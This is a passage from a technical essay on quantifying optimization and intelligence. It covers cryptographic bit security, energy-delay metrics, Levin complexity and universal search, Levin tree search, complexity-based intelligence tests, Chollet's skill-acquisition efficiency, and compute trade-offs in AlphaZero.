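|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.36 | 9.45 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.53 | 3.07 |

None of the three dominates another. Doubling the weight on compression breaks the tie in favour of a and lifts c into second place. But c beats a only if β exceeds α, and beats b only if α exceeds β, so no exponents can put c first. A balanced system can therefore fail to rank first under every weighting in a formula of this kind, even if no rival dominates it.

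### Bit security

Cryptographers settled on a score much like surplus bits because an attacker with no skill can make fewer guesses in exchange for a lower chance of success. Suppose a cipher has a secret key of λ bits. An attacker can try all 2^λ keys and be certain to succeed, or guess once and succeed with probability 2^−λ. Any number of guesses in between gives a proportional chance. A good measure of the cipher's security should be the same for all these attacks, since the attacker knows nothing useful in any of them.

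The usual formula does so. Lee (2024), in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, states it as the minimum, over all possible attacks, of

log₂(T/ε)

where T is the cost of the attack and ε its probability of success. Trying everything gives log₂(2^λ / 1) = λ, and a single guess gives log₂(1 / 2^−λ) = λ. The formula also has a practical meaning. An attacker who repeats an attack 1/ε times spends T/ε, and by then has succeeded at least once with a probability of about 63%.

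An attack's surplus bits are the amount by which its log₂(T/ε) falls below that of brute force. Suppose an attack on a 128-bit key takes as much computation as T = 2^100 trials and succeeds with probability ε = 2^−10, so its log₂(T/ε) is 110. Brute force with the same computation would succeed with probability 2^−28, so the attack has a surplus of 128 − 110 = 18 bits. Surplus bits describe a single attack, whereas bit security describes the cipher by its best attack.

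The same formula is now used for language models. Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025 measuring a model on a problem by its "cost-of-pass", the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, explains in a 2026 review of capability measures that this is the expected cost of getting a correct answer by independent retries. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $2. A model that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in twenty has a cost-of-pass of $1, which is half as much, so it is one doubling ahead.

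Retrying works only if the attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Some attacks try to answer a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a string is random or came from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Random guessing is right half the time, so cryptographers set ε to the attacker's chance of success minus one half. Repeating the attack does not raise that chance, because the attacker never learns which guesses were right.

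Here the usual formula, log₂(T/ε), gives strange results. Lee describes simple tests that, for a generator with a λ-bit seed, achieve an ε on the order of 2^(−λ/2) in time proportional to λ. For a 128-bit seed, ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 71, although the tests do not recover the seed.

Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, proposed a definition that allows the attacker to declare failure instead of guessing. It agrees with the usual formula for key searches, but for yes-or-no problems it uses the square of the attacker's advantage ε. This is consistent with the fact that detecting a small bias of δ in a coin takes about 1/δ² tosses. Squaring ε raises the generator's security from 71 bits to 135, so the simple tests no longer imply that a 128-bit seed gives less than 128 bits of security.

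Lee objected that the definition depends on a hypothetical random variable with no clear meaning, and that it can assign different amounts of security to two essentially identical problems. Lee's alternative measures the work an attacker must do before an observer who sees only wins and losses can tell the attacker from a dummy that learns nothing.

The dispute matters for surplus bits because, like the usual formula, they assume that blind effort raises the chance of success at a known rate. A reliable checker guarantees that rate. With the fallible checkers that Yano and colleagues modelled, more samples can lower accuracy, and the log₂ N term then deducts gains that the extra trials did not produce.

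### Energy and delay

Chip designers can trade off energy against speed by changing the supply voltage. A higher voltage makes a chip run faster but use more energy per operation. In the simplest model, energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, and the time a task takes is inversely proportional to the voltage. The table compares one chip doing the same task at two voltages.

| Measure | 1 volt | 2 volts |
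|---|---|---|
| Time t | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
| Energy E | 1 joule | 4 joules |
| E × t | 1 | 2 |
| E × t² | 1 | 1 |

The chip scores better at the lower voltage on energy or energy times delay, and better at the higher voltage on time. Only E × t² gives it the same score at both. Martin, Nyströem and Penzes (2001), in *ET^2*, proved that a design with the best E × t² also has the best energy and delay, as long as designers can trade energy for speed by changing the voltage. Engineers can therefore compare designs without first agreeing on a voltage.

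In logarithms, the measure is log₂ E + 2 log₂ t. The coefficient of 2 is an exchange rate, because halving the time by raising the voltage takes two doublings of energy. Surplus bits have the same structure, but brute-force search sets the exchange rate instead of voltage. Doubling the number of trials N adds one bit, so the coefficient on log₂ N is 1. For Grover search the coefficient is 2, and B − 2 log₂ T stays at about 0.70 however many queries T the quantum computer makes.

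For chips, the exchange rate between energy and time depends on the technology. In *How Device Properties Influence Energy-Delay Metrics and the Energy-Efficiency of Parallel Computations*, Stanley-Marbell (2015) writes the measure as E^a × T^b, where E is energy and T is running time, and chooses a and b so that the quantity to ignore cancels out. To ignore the maximum supply voltage, the measure is E × T^(2/(α−1)), where α describes how steeply clock speed rises with voltage. With α = 2 this is E × T². Fitted to twelve chip designs published between 1986 and 2012, α ranged from 1.0 to 3.61. The exponent on time is about 0.8 at α = 3.61 and about 9.5 at α = 1.21. Using E × T² for all twelve designs would not cancel out the maximum supply voltage for most of them.

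A single formula of this kind also can't cancel out every factor. To cancel out the total amount of work, the measure has to be E/T, which is just average power. Stanley-Marbell shows that no choice of a and b cancels both the work and the maximum voltage. Surplus bits likewise cancel out only the trade-off between blind trials and bits, so counting only trials would credit Smith's meet-in-the-middle attack with 25 surplus bits that came from using memory.

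### Surplus bits still depend on the budget

Blind search gets nearly the same surplus at every budget, but other systems usually don't, so which of two systems scores higher can depend on the budget. Suppose one program gets 30 bits from 2^10 trials and 32 bits from 2^20, while another gets 20 and 40 bits from the same budgets. The first program leads by 20 surplus bits to 10 at the small budget but trails by 12 to 20 at the large one.

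A gap in surplus bits between two systems therefore doesn't measure how many times more resources the lower-scoring one would need to catch up. To match each system's result, brute force would need some multiple of that system's budget, and Y's lead of 6 bits over X means that this multiple is 64 times as large for Y. But X might catch up with only twice its resources, or never.

METR's review deals with this problem for scores in general. One of its measures is the ratio of human to AI agent spending needed to reach the same target score. This ratio is the same at every target only if the two curves of score against spending differ by a constant factor in spending. METR doubts that this holds between generations of AI models, because newer ones seem to reach scores that older ones could hardly reach at any price.

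Similarly, a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out that nobody knows what either of Yudkowsky's two minds would achieve with the other's resources. The commenter also doubted that a human mind with ten times the memory would work even slightly better, since it might not be able to handle so much information. The first mind might reach 90 bits with a second trillion operations, or it might stay at 40.

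Natural selection is the hardest case for subtraction. Yudkowsky's figure of 10^44 experiments has a base-2 logarithm of about 146, while a team of engineers that runs a million experiments has one of 20. Subtraction therefore takes only 126 more bits from natural selection's score than from the team's, despite its billions of years of trial and error. Natural selection accumulates improvements, so a butterfly probably represents far more than 146 bits of optimization, and natural selection would outrank the engineers on that task, since they cannot yet build one. Yudkowsky's own comparison gave both sides equal resources, but no team of engineers has ever been able to run anywhere near 10^44 experiments.

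## Price knowledge against computation time: Levin complexity and universal search

Surplus bits include a deduction for the number of trials a system's resources would allow, but none for what the system knew beforehand. Suppose two programs have to find the 56-bit key of a cipher. One works it out from intercepted messages. The other has the key written into its code and prints it in about the time of a single trial. The second program gets 56 surplus bits, the maximum for this task, although whoever wrote the key into it did all the work. A fair comparison also needs a deduction for knowledge, in a unit that can be added to the deduction for time.

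Leonid Levin published the basis for pricing knowledge against computation time in 1973. His paper is famous for a theorem on NP-completeness, the theory of which problems are as hard as satisfiability. Its other theorem describes a method for solving any problem whose answers a program can check. Ray Solomonoff later remarked that few people appreciated the importance of this second result, in a passage quoted at the start of *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017).

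### Running every program at once

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, introduces the method with two programs. If nobody knows which will solve a problem faster, a computer can give each half its time and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Schmidhuber gives a practical example in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. A planning program can follow one line of moves to its end before trying another, or advance all lines together. Advancing them together is often better, but it may fill the memory and force the program to use the disk, which can slow it down by a factor of 10,000. Splitting the time equally between the two strategies limits the slowdown to a factor of two compared with the faster one.

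Levin's universal search runs all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the time. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets the share 2^−l(p), so each extra bit halves its share. The shares add up to at most 1 because no program may be the beginning of a longer one, just as no phone number is the beginning of another.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version of universal search that works in phases. In phase i, the computer runs each program p of length l(p) ≤ i bits in turn for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, including the steps for checking its output. The search ends if an output passes the check. Otherwise, the next phase starts over with double the allowance for every program. Since the shares 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps.

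Suppose two programs solve the same problem. One is 20 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps, and the other is 30 bits long and runs for one step.

| Phase | Steps for the 20-bit program | Steps for the 30-bit program | Most steps for all programs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | About 1 million |
| 25 | 32 | 0 | About 34 million |
| 29 | 512 | 0 | About 540 million |
| 30 | 1,024 | 1 | About 1.1 billion |

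Both programs finish in phase 30, after about 2^30 search steps. The short program is easier to find but slower to run, and the two differences cancel exactly.

In general, a program finishes in the first phase where 2^(i − l(p)) is at least t(p), the number of steps it takes to run and have its output checked. The whole search therefore takes about 2^l(p) × t(p) steps. Earlier phases and rounding add at most a factor of four. The logarithm of the search time is

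l(p) + log₂ t(p)

The Levin complexity of an output x, or Kt(x), is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that produce x, where t(p) counts only the running time. Leaving out log₂ t(p) gives Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for x, which no program can compute in general. Kt is computable because, once a program that produces x with a sum of k is known, any program that runs for more than 2^k steps must have a larger sum, so only finitely many candidates remain.

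### One bit of knowledge for one doubling of time

Universal search is brute force over programs instead of outcomes, and it sets an exchange rate. A program that is one bit longer takes twice as long to find, so a bit of built-in knowledge costs as much as a doubling of running time. This makes it possible to charge a system for both on one scale. If a program achieves B bits of optimization, its score is

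B − l(p) − log₂ t(p)

If each random trial takes one step, this score compares the number of trials needed for an equally good result with the number of steps universal search would need to find and run the program. If the 20-bit and 30-bit programs both achieve 50 bits of optimization, each scores 20. Counting only surplus bits would give the short program 40 and the long one 50, because it leaves out the ten extra bits the long program started with.

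The program that prints the cipher key now scores slightly below zero. It achieves 56 bits, but the key takes up 56 bits of its code and the instruction to print it takes a few more. Storing the answer works no better when many outcomes are acceptable. If one outcome in every 2^B is acceptable, a program could store the position of an acceptable one in some fixed list, but that position typically takes about B bits to write.

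Nor can anyone get a high score by picking a program after seeing the answer. If the preferences came from shuffling the outcomes at random, the chance that a given program's output scores at least l(p) + D bits would be at most 2^−(l(p) + D). Since the shares 2^−l(p) sum to at most 1, these chances sum to at most 2^−D over all programs. So the chance that some program beats its own length by 20 bits is at most one in a million. A score of 20 is therefore evidence that the problem has structure that the program exploits.

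But subtracting code length can give a good program a low score on a small task. Dynamic programming finds the shortest ten-stop delivery route with a surplus of 10.5 bits. If its code takes 2,000 bits, its score on one route is about −1,990, far below that of a program that just prints the best order. Since the code is written only once, its length should be subtracted only once over many routes. The score then rises by 10.5 bits per route and becomes positive at the 191st. A program that stores routes never reaches a positive score, because each new route adds 21.8 bits of optimization and at least as many bits of code.

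### Jumps, speed priors and reusable solutions

Solomonoff had used much the same quantity before he met Levin. He divided the time T that a solution needs by P, the probability the searcher assigns to that solution. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, quotes his account of naming T/P the "conceptual jump size". When P is 2^−l(p), the logarithm of T/P is Levin's sum. T/P has the same form as the cryptographers' T/ε, with the searcher's probability for the solution in place of an attacker's chance of success.

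P changes as the searcher learns. Suppose a machine has learned a useful 20-bit routine from earlier problems and can now call it by a 5-bit name. Any solution that contains the routine is then 15 bits shorter, and the jump to it is about 33,000 times smaller. Solomonoff wanted to use this to design training sequences, which are lists of problems in which every jump is small enough for the machine to make.

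Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) applies the same principle to a sequence of tasks. It keeps each successful program in storage that later programs can read and copy but not overwrite. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and the other half on fresh programs. An earlier method of his raised the probability of whatever had worked last, which could slow down the next search. OOPS limits this slowdown to a small factor, such as eight, or three bits on the logarithmic scale. *The New AI* points out that this kind of guarantee, unlike the usual ones in computer science, does not ignore huge constant slowdowns.

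In the experiments, OOPS first learned to write k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30, in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for up to 30 disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. Reusing the earlier program sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, so learning the first task saved about ten bits on the second. But Schmidhuber supplied some of the knowledge by choosing the order of the tasks and giving the programming language instructions suited to them.

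Schmidhuber also proposed the speed prior, a probability distribution that gives little weight to data that take long to compute. A machine that learns by prediction could use it as a starting assumption. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that a variant of it can predict any random source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Computing the variant itself takes far longer, at worst doubly exponential time, even though the variant penalizes slow computation.

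Hutter's own algorithm challenges the exchange rate. It spends 10% of its time going through mathematical proofs, looking for one that shows that some program solves the problem within some time bound. Another 10% goes to calculating those bounds for the case at hand, and 80% to running the program with the lowest bound so far. If a provably correct program has the time bound t(x) on input x, the algorithm takes at most

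5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where c and d depend on the program but not on x. It needs no check of the output, because the proof replaces it. The constant c is enormous. It doubles with every bit in the length of the proof, and a proof of only 100 bits already takes it past 10^32 steps.

Levin's search multiplies the running time by 2^l(p) at every problem size, while c is a fixed addition that matters less as the inputs grow. A searcher that has to find its program by testing outputs therefore takes twice as long for each bit of the program it doesn't know. On a large enough problem, a searcher that can prove things about programs spends only a tiny fraction of its running time getting the same knowledge.

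### Levin tree search

Many problems, such as puzzles, require a sequence of choices, and the possible sequences form a tree. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) adapts Levin's idea to such trees. The searcher has a policy, usually a neural network, that gives each move a probability. The probability π of a position at depth d is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it. At each step, Levin tree search picks the position with the lowest d/π and generates the moves that follow it.

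The formula has to include depth because a search guided by probability alone can run forever without finding a solution. Suppose the first move leads with probability 1/2 into an endless corridor with no further choices, and otherwise into a region that splits in two at every step and contains the solution. Every position in the corridor has probability 1/2, while the solution has probability at most 1/4, so a search that always takes the most probable position never leaves the corridor. Under d/π, the value of each corridor position grows with depth, so the search switches to the other region after about four of them.

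Orseau and colleagues proved that the search reaches a solution after at most d/π expansions, where d is the solution's depth and π is its probability. Call this ratio the solution's cost, c. Every position expanded before the solution costs at most c, so the depth at the end of each explored branch is at most c times the probability there. The explored tree contains no more positions than the sum of these depths, and the probabilities at the ends of the branches add up to at most 1, so the search makes at most c expansions.

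The logarithm of the bound is log₂ d + log₂(1/π), which has the same form as Levin's sum. The depth d stands for running time, and log₂(1/π) is the number of bits of knowledge the policy lacks. If a solution is 20 moves deep, a policy that gives each right move a probability of 0.5 is guaranteed to find it within about 21 million expansions. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the bound to 165 expansions, which reduces its logarithm by 17 bits.

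The bound is also fairly tight. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower bound that differs from it by a factor of about A − 1 times the average depth of the explored branches, where A is the number of possible moves. With four moves and an average depth of 20, that factor is 60, or about six bits. According to *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021), a search with an uninformative policy essentially explores the tree level by level, as brute force would. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal can greatly improve the bound, but a bad estimate can make it worse.

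Like Kt, the bound counts only the best single solution. When a problem has many improbable solutions, Orseau and colleagues recommend sampling paths at random, because the chance of success is then the sum of the solutions' probabilities. Grace Solomonoff makes a similar point by comparing two imaginary strings. The first has a single program of 100 bits, and the second has 2^50 programs of 110 bits each. If running times were equal, Kt would be lower for the first string. But a randomly drawn program is one of the 110-bit programs with probability 2^−60, and the 100-bit program with probability 2^−100.

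Missing knowledge also adds less search time when the searcher can recognize progress along the way. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) describe a binary tree with one solution at depth 100 and 1,000 marked positions at depth 50, one of which has the solution below it. Ordinary Levin tree search may need 2^99 expansions. A search that first finds the marks and then starts again below each of them needs about 2^61. Not knowing which mark is the right one accounts for 10 of the 61 in that exponent.

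√LTS starts a new search at every position and divides the time among these searches according to weights. In the best case, with q useful restarting points, it reduces a search of T steps to about q × T^(1/q) steps, because the steps for the separate parts add instead of multiplying. For T = 2^40 and q = 4, that is about 4,000 steps instead of a trillion, apart from a constant factor.

*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) presents ways to compute the weights during the search. One groups positions into densely connected regions, such as the rooms of a maze, and favours positions in regions that the search has barely explored. Another favours positions that a neural network estimates to be close to the goal. Searches using these weights handled complex puzzles on which methods that generate explicit subgoals failed.

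A language model can also serve as the policy, since it gives a probability to every continuation of a text. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to the reasoning steps of four language models, on block stacking, logic questions and sorting. With a fixed number of queries to the model, the search was at least as accurate as the standard search methods. The guarantee is weaker than for puzzles because it covers only the reasoning steps the model sampled and limits the time to the first finished answer, which may be wrong.

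### Kt as a measure of difficulty

Like bits of optimization, the score B − l(p) − log₂ t(p) can be very high for an easy task. A program of perhaps 100 bits can write ten million identical digits in about ten million steps, so its score is 9,999,999 − 100 − 23, still almost ten million. Kt is more useful here as a measure of the task's difficulty than as a deduction from the score. The smallest l(p) + log₂ t(p) among programs that complete this task is about 123 bits, which measures how hard the task is for a universal search. A program that produces a music file that sounds nice must contain or compute a tune, which probably takes thousands of bits, so Kt ranks that task as harder, as people do.

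José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have used Kt in this way since the late 1990s. In their C-test, people continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9 and continues with m. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a Kt of 14 and continues with d. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that people's C-test results correlated strongly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But in 2003 other researchers wrote a simple specialized program that did reasonably well on some IQ tests, so a good score on such series did not prove that a machine was generally intelligent.

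*Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) extended the measure from series to tasks in general. A task's difficulty is the minimum, over all policies that reach a set performance threshold, of the policy's length plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. The definition has to include the threshold because a lower one makes the task easier. If chance affects the results, the searcher must also try each policy several times to be confident that it works, which adds another term to Kt. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) examined how to weight tasks by such a difficulty function when combining them into one score.

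This measure of difficulty separates subtraction from satisfiability, even when both score the same number of bits of optimization. A subtraction program might take 100 bits and 40 steps, for a difficulty of about 105. If exhaustive search is the policy with the lowest difficulty for a 40-variable formula, and its program takes 200 bits, the difficulty is about 240. A cleverer solver with a longer program would lower the difficulty only if it cut the running time by more than a factor of two per added bit.

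In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that could measure systems of any intelligence and speed, and that would give a better estimate the longer it ran. The anYnt project turned the theory into a prototype with seven small worlds of three to nine connected cells. In each world, two objects called Good and Evil move in a fixed pattern, leaving rewards and penalties behind. Larger worlds have longer patterns. A subject makes 350 moves in total, which takes a person about 20 minutes. The rewards and penalties balance out, so an agent that moves at random has an expected score of zero.

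The project first tested Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. As expected, its scores fell as the theoretical difficulty rose, and it did better than a random agent. But when people took the same test, the expected gap between them and Q-learning did not appear. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the worlds were small enough for Q-learning to store a table of every situation, and that people could not carry over what they learned from one world to the next. Grading by complexity worked within Q-learning's own results, but it did not put Q-learning and people on a common scale.

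### Intelligence density

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines a system's "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. The measure penalizes knowledge, through description length, but not computation time. The table applies the definition to multiplication, using Choi's estimates of the description lengths.

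| System | Description (bits) | log₂ of outputs | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logic gate | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Table of one-digit products | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Table of two-digit products | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Multiplication algorithm, two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Multiplication algorithm, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |

As the numbers grow, tables get worse while the algorithm gets better without limit. Choi uses this difference to define knowing. A system knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of its independent outputs grows without bound. The score B − l(p) − log₂ t(p) distinguishes the route program from a list of stored routes in the same way.

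Like plain division of achievement by resources, the density favors small systems. A logic gate has a higher density than the multiplication algorithm until the numbers being multiplied have more than 30 digits, and Choi accepts that brains and language models, with their trillions of bits, have a low density in any single subject. The test for knowing is therefore based on how the density grows rather than how high it is.

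Leaving out time is a more serious problem. A program that multiplies by repeated addition is at most as long as one that uses the schoolbook method, since it needs no table of products, so its intelligence density is at least as high. But for two 20-digit numbers it may need 10^20 additions, which would take 3,000 years at a billion per second, while the schoolbook method needs a few hundred steps. Levin's sum is nearly 60 bits higher for the slow program.

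### The constant, the language and the memory

The factor 2^l(p) makes universal search useless for long programs. Finding the 2,000-bit route program would take 2^2,000 steps, far beyond Lloyd's limit of about 2^399 for the whole universe. Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying, "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." A measurer can score an existing program from its length and running time without running the search. But a task's difficulty is the minimum score over all programs, and finding that minimum does require the search. For anything larger than a letter series, the best known program gives only an upper limit on the difficulty.

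Program length also depends on the language, or reference machine. For any two languages, the lengths of an output's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant that is the same for every output, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This bound is useful only for long descriptions. If the translator takes 100 bits, the choice of language can outweigh the difference between a letter series with a Kt of 9 and one with a Kt of 14. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues warn that results on very small worlds depend heavily on the reference machine.

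Changing the programming language can even reverse a ranking, which changing the unit cannot do to surplus bits on a single task. Suppose two programs achieve the same result in the same time, one with 300 bits of code and the other with 330. If the longer program sorts a list, it might shrink to 250 bits in a language with a built-in sorting instruction, while the other stays at 300. The measurer therefore has to choose the language before seeing the systems, as with exchange rates between resources.

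Kt leaves out memory and energy. Hernández-Orallo ignores memory in task difficulty because using n bits of memory takes at least n steps, so running time already accounts for it, and because memory and time have different units. Running time does limit how much memory a program can use, but Kt treats a program that fills a gigabyte the same as one that reuses a kilobyte for equally many steps. Kt would still count nothing for the memory that gives the meet-in-the-middle attack on a cipher its 25 bits. Özkural's version, which replaces running time with energy, accounts for electricity but keeps the same trade-off with program length.

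### Programs found by gradient descent

The length term works very badly for neural networks. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 saves 48 billion bits and lowers accuracy by a few points in the iPhone tests. Since each doubling of running time adds only one bit, this saving would offset 48 billion doublings, more than any computer could ever run.

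Blind search could never have found either file, so gradient descent must need much less than a doubling of computation time for each bit. The slope of the error gives the direction to move every weight at once, much as a checker that counts matching digits lets a program fix them one by one. Many different settings of the weights also produce nearly the same behaviour, so the file holds fewer bits of knowledge than its length. The advantage disappears when the checker gives no such partial feedback. For example, if a cipher's checker returns only "right" or "wrong", the error has no slope, and gradient descent is no better than guessing the key.

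Gradient descent also moves only to nearby networks, so it may miss a short program that no gradual path leads to. In the online discussion *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius argued that small steps from second to second need not confine a mind in the long run. For example, someone who wants to build a car doesn't have to try random designs until one works. That may be true of a trained system that reasons, but it doesn't show how much computation the training itself uses for each bit.

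A theoretical result restores the rate of one bit per doubling, at least as a limit. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) derives the largest speed-up that training data can give a solver that can check its answers. The base-2 logarithm of this speed-up equals the information that the data and the solution share, which is the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. Thirty shared bits can make the search at most 2^30 times faster. The complexity of the process that generated the data also limits the speed-up, so data from a simple source can help only a little.

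These are limits for an ideal learner, and Achille and Soatto do not prove that gradient descent reaches them. A model with unlimited computation and a checker can solve every task by brute force without learning anything that transfers. They call such models "savants". A learner has a reason to learn the shared bits only if it is penalized for computation time.

For a trained model, the measure should count the probability that the model gives to a solution, as Levin tree search does, instead of the size of the file. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 2,000 steps. The missing knowledge adds about 10 bits and the time about 11, so the model is about 21 bits away from the solution. If further training raises its success rate to one in two, the distance falls to about 12 bits. Neither total includes the resources used in training.

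## Charge for learning as well as for use

A developer pays for training once, however many times people use the result. Dividing that payment among the uses gives an amortized cost:

cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost

Suppose a stream of separate problems each takes 40 bits of optimization to solve. An untrained searcher solves each one by brute force in 2^40 operations. A trained searcher used 2^60 operations to learn how such problems work, and now solves each in 2^10. It saves almost 2^40 operations per problem, so it breaks even after about 2^60 / 2^40 = 2^20 problems, or roughly a million.

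If each trial takes one operation, the untrained searcher's surplus is 40 − 40 = 0 bits, however many problems it solves. The trained searcher's surplus is 40 minus the base-2 logarithm of its amortized number of operations per problem.

| Problems solved | Operations per problem, training included | Surplus bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^60 | −20 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 2^40 | 0 |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 2^30 | 10 |
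| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 2^20 | 20 |
| 2^50 | 2^11 | 29 |
| No limit | 2^10 | 30 |

The searcher is the same in every row, but its surplus ranges over 50 bits. Up to about a trillion problems, each doubling of the number of uses adds one bit to the surplus. If two firms trained identical programs and one found a thousand times as many customers, its program would score ten bits higher. The measurer therefore has to state the assumed number of uses next to the score. A rough guess is good enough for many purposes, since a tenfold error changes the score by at most 3.3 bits.

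### Running cost, total cost or learning

Someone choosing between two finished systems for future work can ignore the resources spent on training, because neither choice recovers them. If only the resources used in running are counted, the trained searcher gets credit for its full 30 bits.

A measure of intelligence that counts only the operations used at run time, though, rewards anyone who does the work beforehand. A developer who knew the next billion problems could solve them all by brute force, store the answers and look each one up in eight operations. The surplus would be 37 bits, higher than the trained searcher's, although the developer learned nothing. Counting the operations used to prepare the answers brings the surplus back to zero if each problem comes up once. A penalty for program length doesn't have the same effect. If a 60-bit routine took 2^60 operations to find, the length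 penalty would subtract 60 bits once, which two problems would make up, while it would take a million problems to make up for the operations.

The amortized total suits a developer deciding whether to train a system at all. The developer has to forecast the number of uses, and any error in the forecast carries over into the score.

A third option is to measure the learning itself. In the post that proposed dividing optimization by resources, Yudkowsky also suggested measuring how much "prior cognitive optimization" it would take to achieve the same result with equal or fewer resources. For the trained searcher, this is the work of finding a method that needs only 2^10 operations per problem. If nobody knows a way to find one with fewer operations, that work is the 2^60 operations of training. Training that takes more operations therefore raises this score but lowers the amortized one. However,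 a desk calculator would also score well because designing it took engineers a lot of work, so the score reflects the designers' intelligence at least as much as the device's.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes a system that learns from the program it produces. If an algorithm trains a neural network to play a game, the algorithm is the "intelligent system" and the finished network is a "skill program". Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills.

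His formula uses H, the length of the shortest program that does a task well enough. Three quantities are fractions of H:

- Priors, P, are the share of that program's information that the system has before training.
- Experience, E, is the relevant information that the system receives in training and doesn't yet have, added up over all the steps.
- Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share still missing after combining the initial system with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is zero if whatever worked in training also works in the test.

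The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill level the task requires and ω is the value the measurer places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training, C, that gets the system to that level, with each weighted by its probability p(C).

Suppose the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and three learners all reach the required skill.

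| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 200 relevant bits and learns the rest at first sight | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Starts with the same 200 bits but has to see everything twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Starts with 900 relevant bits | 0.9 | 0.1 | At most 0.1 | At most 0.10 |

The third learner scores low because its priors both raise the denominator and leave little for it to work out. The formula doesn't penalize irrelevant knowledge, or repeated lessons once the system has absorbed them.

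In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. On Chollet's definition, an expert who has stopped learning keeps her skill but shows no intelligence by using it, which is hard to reconcile with how people ordinarily use the word.

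The formula also leaves out computation, time and energy. Chollet lists these, along with the risks of learning by experience, as factors that others could add, and says that efficiency with information often goes together with efficiency in energy and risk.

But learning can take a great deal of computation and almost no new information. A program that contains the rules of a board game already has, in Chollet's sense, almost all the information that perfect play requires, since a short instruction to search every line of play would complete it. Its priors for the game are close to 1 and the generalization difficulty is close to 0, so his measure would give it almost no credit for learning to play well. Training makes such a program faster, which takes a lot of computation but no information beyond the rules, so only a measure that counts computation can register the training.

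### Exchanging training for running

Board games have also provided the cleanest measurements of how much computation at run time a given amount of training replaces. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a tree search looks ahead from them. A developer can therefore improve its play by training the network longer or by searching more positions before each move.

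The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The snapshots played about 700 million matches against each other. Jones turned the results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts each one's chance of winning, and set the rating of perfect play to zero.

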